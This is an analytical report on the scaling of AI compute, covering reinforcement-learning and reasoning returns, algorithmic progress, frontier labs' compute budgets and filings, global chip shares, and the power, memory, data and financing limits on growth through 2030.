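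A 50% success rate is useful only when a person checks the work. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of only about ten minutes at 99%. The tasks also come from programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, so the chart does not show how many jobs AI could do.

### Reinforcement learning

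In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It also partly avoids the shortage of training text, because the model produces its own material.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying the returns. They found that a model's success rate on new problems follows an S-curve:

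R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, Rₘₐₓ is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 1, a tenth of M gives 9% of the possible gain, M gives 50%, and ten times M gives 91%. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore raise the success rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the model is on the curve.

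Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and accurately forecast the next 50,000. But the curve's ceiling applies only to a particular model, data set and method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. So although reinforcement learning is an alternative to building large models, it also gives labs another reason to build them.

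More recent work disagrees about the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because most training runs stop long before a plateau. The industry plans in multiples of ten, but forecasts in mathematics were reliable only up to about twice the compute, and those in coding and planning were less reliable. The frontier labs presumably know more, but Cunningham and colleagues describe scaling laws for reinforcement learning as "largely unpublished".

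Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to training budgets because labs started from a low base. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining, so it could have increased reinforcement learning compute 27-fold before the two were equal. OpenAI increased its own more than tenfold between its first two major reasoning models, o1 and o3. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger total budget.

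### Longer reasoning

Labs can also let a trained model work longer on each answer, writing out intermediate steps and checking them. Bengio and colleagues report that this brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Giving a model more compute when it runs also brings diminishing returns. When the organisation ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on visual puzzles in December 2024, using 172 times as much compute raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that training a model with ten times more compute helps about as much as running the existing model with 9 to 90 times more compute. The range is wide partly because the estimates combine two studies of different tasks.

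A lab pays for training once but pays for reasoning on every answer. Extra training is therefore the better investment for a model that answers billions of routine questions, while longer reasoning makes more sense for a few very hard problems, such as an unsolved question in mathematics.

### Better algorithms may need bigger computers

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of this factor, ranging from 1.5 to 10, though these do not all cover the same parts of training or the same scale of compute.

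Calculations of effective compute assume that better algorithms help small and large models equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important ones do not. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The combined saving was only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate savings would give, because the improvements partly overlapped.

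Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a change that helps more as models grow. LSTMs, which made up most leading language models before 2017, read text in order and carry a running memory. Transformers can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. They needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text account for 88% of the gains they could explain at 2023 levels of compute.

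That estimate relies on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. If it is right, part of what looks like steady invention is a few old ideas becoming more useful as computers get bigger. Algorithmic progress would then slow if compute stopped growing, and labs with small computers would gain less from it than the usual figures suggest.

### GPT-4.5

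In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. The model relied mainly on more pretraining, without the long reasoning of o1. OpenAI's researchers later said that they had achieved the tenfold step up from GPT-4 they had aimed for, and that the scaling laws had held.

GPT-4.5 was better than its predecessor but poor value. It scored 71.4% on GPQA, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. But o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason, scored 79.7%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini was wider on a mathematics competition, where they scored 36.7% and 87.3% respectively. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o and almost 70 times that of o3-mini.

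In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which performed about as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price. The technical prediction had been right, but the extra ability was not worth the price to most customers. Large models may still prove worthwhile. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reinforcement learning, which might have improved it greatly, since larger models seem to gain more from it.

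### Is scaling running out?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in December 2024 that pretraining in its existing form would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. A year later he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform AI, largely because models still generalise much worse than people.

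Sara Hooker, former head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argues in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the link between compute and performance is weakening. She cites small recent models that beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Llama 3 was trained on far more text. The 6ND rule gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute rather than a twentieth. That is still a large saving, but it does not show that extra compute has stopped helping, because a lab can combine better methods with more compute.

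Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes the more basic objection that systems trained mainly to predict text will never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, however large they become. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that deep learning is reaching its limits because its systems remain unreliable. He is also sceptical of METR's chart, and *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in his newsletter, warns that an intriguing graph need not mean much.

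The results of 2026 are strong evidence against a general wall. Besides the year's mathematical proofs, Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. Sutskever's argument looks more plausible, since Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps, and the faster progress since late 2024 began with a new method rather than simply a larger model.

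The successes are mostly in work that a computer can check, and the evidence is weaker elsewhere. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results support Marcus on reliability, but they don't show that reliability has stopped improving. Achievements in mathematics and code do little to test LeCun's claim about the physical world.

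Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about a sixfold gain a year. By a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale, methods account for slightly more than half of the combined progress. The effects of compute and methods are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning is a method that uses a lot of compute, and some algorithms help only in large models.

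Method may have become more important since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

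## How much of the computing power goes into training models?

A lab that doubles its computing power may not double the size of its next training run, because it also uses compute to serve customers and run experiments. The published figures suggest that these two uses take most of its compute.

Labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on work such as smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

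Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The labs did not publish the cost of their final training runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it. They divided the FLOP used to train each released model by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly rental price. Because a lab pays for a model's development before releasing it, they compared each year's spending with the final-run costs of models released over a 12-month period that began three months later.

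The table combines their results with Epoch AI's figures for research and inference spending, and with the cloud bills in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are based largely on press reports.

| | Compute bill | R&D, including final runs | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | about 26% | 9.6% |
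| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $180 million | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $192 million | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

On these figures, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. The shares in the last column are rough, and those for the Chinese labs cover a full year of spending. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending shown in the column, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix failed jobs or wait for the next one.

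A lab behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked elsewhere or train on a leading model's answers. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is about the same as OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

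Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Kahn puts its cost of revenue, roughly the cost of serving customers, at $2.4 billion.

The $9.7 billion cannot be compute alone, because all compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion, according to the filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives $18.808 billion for nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which also leaves $8.945 billion for the first six months. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $5.6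 billion for the second quarter, which is consistent with that total because it leaves a plausible $3.3 billion for the first quarter. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's entire R&D budget, including researchers' pay.

The $2.4 billion is harder to check, because the $8.945 billion combines customers' use with research. If the $2.4 billion is right, serving customers cost only 15% of revenue, which is low but not absurd. SemiAnalysis estimates reported by R&D World put the equivalent cost at under 30% in May 2026, and later at under 15% for one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

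If the $2.4 billion figure is right, inference accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, and at least $6.5 billion went elsewhere, presumably mostly to research and training. The R&D share would then have risen from 60% in 2025 to about 73%, even as revenue grew rapidly. OpenAI's R&D share fell between 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic's rise would mean that growing sales do not always crowd out research. None of the published accounts shows how much of Anthropic's research money went into final training runs.

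Spending is also an imperfect guide to how much compute a lab gets. Anthropic's compute bill jumped to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that about half of this went to short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute but ended the year with about two thirds as much computing power, perhaps because it rents cheaper Amazon and Google chips, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

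### Have the biggest runs fallen behind?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the record less than doubled in 14 months. Had it grown at the long-run rate of about 4.3 times a year, it would have reached roughly 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5.5 times the 2025 record.

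The slowdown is milder when OpenAI's models are compared only with each other. GPT-6 Astra used 24 to 118 times as much compute as GPT-4, based on the range Aschenbrenner quotes for GPT-4. The models came out three and a half years apart, so compute grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.9 a year. But OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at a factor of three a year.

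Known training runs have grown more slowly than the labs' total compute. But the evidence is thin because labs now seldom publish training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that little data exists on closed frontier models released after early 2025. A single undisclosed run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would put the record for training compute back on trend.

OpenAI could certainly have afforded a larger training run than GPT-6 Astra's. Suppose its chips use a quarter of their theoretical capacity for useful arithmetic, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, and cost $2 an hour. The run would then have needed about a billion H100-hours and cost about $2.1 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the run would take up about 4% of that year's budget. All the chips OpenAI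 had at the end of 2025, working together, could have finished it in 25 days. The cost estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then the run would be a small part of the budget.

OpenAI evidently found better uses for the rest of its computing power. After GPT-4.5, it had reason to doubt that making models bigger would be worthwhile on its own. Experiments can find methods that make every later training run more productive, and inference brings in revenue. A lab can therefore buy far more chips without training a much bigger model. It could also train a much bigger model on the chips it already has, if it were willing to give up experiments or customers.

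### Train once, run many times

A lab trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every doctor has to be trained separately. Training a model is therefore a fixed cost spread across all the copies. A $2 billion training run adds $2 to the cost of each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and a fifth of a cent if it gives a trillion.

Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute can produce more than twice the output. The argument needs two assumptions. First, for a given model, twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies and does twice as much work. Second, a lab can trade training against inference. A better-trained model needs less compute to do the same job, so x times more training makes up for xᶜ times less inference. Together they give:

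output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Doubling both training compute (T) and inference compute (I) multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, where c measures how much inference a lab saves by training more. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, output quadruples. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that ten times more training is worth 9 to 90 times more inference, which implies a c between 0.95 and 1.95.

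If a lab uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 10²⁶ to run it, the model can do 100 billion tasks that take 10¹⁵ FLOP each.

| | Training, FLOP | Inference, FLOP | FLOP per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 100 billion |
| Twice the inference | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 200 billion |
| Twice the training | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 200 billion |
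| Twice both | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 400 billion |

In the last row, the lab uses twice as much total compute and does four times as many tasks. Economists similarly argue that a larger economy can support more human inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. An AI economy would have that advantage too, and could also copy its workers.

Labs can usually trade training compute against inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Each task needs some minimum amount of computation, and more training eventually stops helping. This limits how many times a lab can repeat the doubling, but several rounds could still be profitable.

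The more immediate problem for a lab is that the formula measures tasks rather than revenue, and Epoch AI sets price effects aside. Four times as many tasks may bring in much less than four times the revenue, because customers will pay less for the extra tasks and competitors cut their prices. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

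A lab also needs time to recover the fixed cost of training a model, and models go out of date quickly, as GPT-4.5 did. If a better model replaces the old one after six months, the lab has six months of sales to cover that cost. Sales of released models also have to pay for the lab's other research compute. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI spent about $9 on that compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs.

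Rivals can benefit from that research without paying for it. They may read about a method, work it out from a model's behaviour or train on the model's answers. They can then charge less because they have lower research costs to recover. Increasing returns would normally favour the largest producer, but copying weakens that advantage.

### Who uses the rest of the world's AI compute?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to install after delivery. The table compares this total with Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five leading labs.

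| Lab, December 2025 | Millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% |

If installation takes six months instead, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs' share rises to 51%. The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because outsiders can't see how those companies divide their chips between their frontier labs and everything else.

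Much of the remainder supports older and less conspicuous businesses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Much of the rest is probably used by smaller labs, companies running freely downloadable models, image and video generators, biology and robotics.

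By a rough estimate, the final training runs for the best-known models use 2 to 6% of the world's AI hardware. This assumes that the five labs use 38% of the hardware, devote half to three quarters of that to R&D, and put a tenth to a fifth of their R&D compute into final runs. The estimate could be far off, because it applies ratios from a few companies to all five and treats shares of spending as shares of chips. But a forecast that scales up model size in line with the hyperscalers' spending leaves out most of what the chips are used for.

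OpenAI and Anthropic have a growing share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If the two companies started with 20% between them and their combined computing power kept growing at OpenAI's rate relative to the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Some of their growth comes from other frontier labs' existing chips rather than new ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI.

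## How long can computing capacity keep growing this fast?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, as training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from better chips, with a dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more computing power each year since 2023.

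Labs spend some of the extra money on longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little sense, because a lab that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. On the current trend, labs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless labs added chips faster.

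The world's total computing capacity is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Growth of 70% a year in hyperscalers' spending, combined with the 49% improvement in chips, gives almost exactly the current rate. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Bogaart and colleagues note that supply can also jump. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, in a single quarter of 2026.

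Training runs can grow faster than total computing capacity only by taking a larger share of it. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while they lasted. If runs kept growing fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share would double every year, and by about 2031 one run would need every AI chip in the world.

### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that the current pace of growth can last until the end of the decade. By then the largest training run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 gigawatts of power, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. The report finds no clear obstacle in investment, data, chips or power before 2030, though it treats investors' willingness to pay as the largest uncertainty.

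The report expected installed computing capacity to grow 2.3 times a year, but a year later, it had roughly tripled in 2025. Training runs grew much less than the trend implied, judging by GPT-6 Astra's, the largest with a public estimate. The 2030 figure is still within reach, because getting from 9.4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of that year requires growth of only about three times a year.

The table projects the current growth in chip sales forward from the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It compares the result with *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. The power column starts from OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent and assumes that computing per watt improves by a third each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

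| End of year | H100 equivalents if yearly sales grow 2.5 times | Dean's forecast | Power needed on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 18 million | 22 GW |
| 2026 | 53 million | 40 million | 44 GW |
| 2027 | 137 million | 100 million | 84 GW |
| 2028 | 345 million | – | 160 GW |
| 2030 | 2.2 billion | – | 560 GW |

### Power

The last row of the table is very unlikely. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projects that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts. If the trend in the table continued, AI chips alone would exceed that during 2028 and need about five times as much by the end of 2030. Chips do not always draw full power, but that could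 not account for a fivefold difference.

The agency attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. By a rough calculation, this would let AI's electricity use grow by a factor of about 3.5 between 2025 and 2030. With the same gains in efficiency, computing capacity would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 each year.

The agency's projection, which assumes governments' stated policies, may be too low. AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. But if the trend continues, AI alone would need that much by the end of 2028.

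Local power shortages are likely to slow growth before any worldwide shortage does. The agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and it expects developers to abandon some of them. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which concentrates the problem there. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants or solar farms with batteries on site, but power equipment is also scarce.

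A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of 2028 should already be under way. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which means the record would double only every 11 months. Labs can partly make up for this slowdown by spreading a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

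### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two closely. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. AI companies can therefore outbid phone and laptop makers for processor production, but they can get more packaging and memory only if suppliers build more factories.

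Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory may have become the tighter constraint since then. Epoch AI found that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. This is weak evidence of scarcity because newer chips also carry more memory.

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit growth in the volume of AI chips to 1.65 times a year until 2027, and processor production to limit it to about 1.25 times a year after that. If AI chips started from 12% of advanced processor production in 2025 and grew at 1.65 times a year, they would need the equivalent of all of 2025's output by late 2029. New factories would postpone the date, but once it arrived, AI companies could no longer grow by taking other industries' share.

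### Training data

Datasets for language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, and that labs could exhaust it before 2027. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 580 trillion tokens.

Images, video and audio might increase the stock of training data tenfold, which would last another 2.3 years at the same rate of growth. It is unclear how much of what a model learns from them is useful for other work. Text written by models looks more promising. DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason, but the model produced trillions of tokens while practising on them. Producing that text also takes compute, so a shortage of human writing need not reduce demand for chips.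 The shortage would do more harm in subjects where computers can't check the model's answers.

### Signals across a cluster

Training a model takes a long series of updates, and each must finish before the next begins. Adding chips reduces the time the arithmetic in each update takes, but not the time signals take to travel between chips. At some point, extra chips would spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another.

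A hypothetical example suggests this limit is some years away. Suppose the 580-trillion-token run lasts nine months and each update uses 60 million tokens. The run would need about 10 million updates, or one every 2.5 seconds. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back, so even a few exchanges per update would take up little of that time. A run with 100 times more compute would need ten times as many tokens. If labs could not make the updates larger, each would have to finish in a quarter of a second, and signal delays would start to matter. That run would come about three years after the 10²⁹ one, in the early 2030s, if compute grew fivefold a year.

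### Spending against GDP

The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, although they spend some of it abroad. If it doubled every year and GDP stayed the same, it would reach 4.8% in 2027, 38% in 2030 and 154% in 2032. The table is based on the assumptions that nominal GDP grows by 5% a year and chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new capacity | Time to 10% of GDP | Time to 100% of GDP |
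|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | Never | Never |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 11 years | 28 years |
| 70% | 2.5 times | 3 years | 7.7 years |
| 100% | 3 times | 2.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 168% | 4 times | 1.5 years | 4 years |

World output is nearly four times as large, so using it instead would add about two doublings. No country could devote close to its whole output to data centres, so the 10% column is more useful. For comparison, American railway investment passed 4% of GDP only in some years. Spending could hardly keep growing by 70% a year beyond about 2029 unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

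The slowdown may come sooner. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of investment in 2027 is 44% above the June forecast for 2026. If chips improve at the same rate, the capacity added in 2027 would be about 2.1 times the capacity added in 2026.

For a while, frontier labs can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking over capacity that others use now. Epoch AI argues that once little of that capacity remains, labs could sustain fourfold annual growth only if total AI spending more than doubled each year, which would require AI to dramatically accelerate economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat from then on, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, so progress could continue.

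### Could lenders stop first?

Anthropic announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for this infrastructure. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, and the $63 billion Broadcom deal in October is consistent with that conclusion.

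These loans show less about lenders' confidence in Anthropic than their size suggests. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Without Broadcom's protection, investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. On the same terms as the first gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom standing behind about $600 billion of it. Lenders could reasonably doubt a promise that large. The Information already calls capital the main bottleneck, in a report on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Capital may limit smaller companies sooner than it limits Broadcom's partners, because companies without a wealthy supplier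 behind them pay much more to borrow.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

The effect depends on whether better algorithms need ever more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. In their model, the length of task an AI system can finish depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to this formula:

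dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute a lab spends on experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a lab's compute grows half as fast, its algorithms improve half as fast, and so its models' time horizons grow half as fast.

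Whitfill and colleagues applied this proportional relationship to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Those dates now look late, because the projection starts from a seven-month doubling time and time horizons have grown faster than that since 2025. The proportional relationship could still hold. In the OpenAI data, time horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate. If that continued, and AI spending only kept pace with GDP while compute grew 1.6 times a year, time horizons would double about every 18 months.

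The evidence for the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms are the same and only size and compute vary, time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off somewhat in the largest models. If returns do diminish in this way, a slowdown in compute growth would cause longer delays. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%.

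If algorithms instead kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute growth, a slowdown in training compute growth from 5-fold to 1.6-fold a year would cut growth in effective compute from 17.5-fold to 5.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at about 60% of its old pace, compared with about 30% if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect something closer to the lower figure. The improvements that matter most at large scale can look modest in small trials, so a lab whose computing capacity stopped growing might never discover them. In 2025 Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. AI progressed rapidly in 2026, and AI systems have now proved several such theorems. The largest known training runs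 grew slowly over that period, but the labs' total compute, including what they use for experiments, kept growing quickly, so this progress doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Neither calculation accounts for AI systems taking over the research. To fully offset the slower growth in compute, these systems would have to raise the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3.5 to about 11.

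## Can AI revenue repay the spending, and what happens if it cannot?

Investors in a data centre need to recover their money, plus a return, before the equipment becomes worthless. The formula for the yearly income they need is the same as for a mortgage payment:

yearly income = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

K is the amount spent, and n is the number of years the asset earns money. The cost of capital, r, is the average yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect. About two thirds of the cost of a campus is computing equipment, and the rest is mostly buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last twenty and the cost of capital is 10%, each $100 billion spent has to bring in $21.5 billion a year, including $17.6 billion for the equipment.

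| Cost of capital | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $28.5 billion | $19.4 billion | $14.3 billion |
| 10% | $30.7 billion | $21.5 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 15% | $34.5 billion | $25.2 billion | $20.2 billion |

At a 10% cost of capital, replacing the equipment after three years instead of five adds $9.2 billion a year, much more than raising the cost of capital to 15% would. Electricity matters less than either. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $100 billion buys about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, and powering it constantly would cost about $1.5 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

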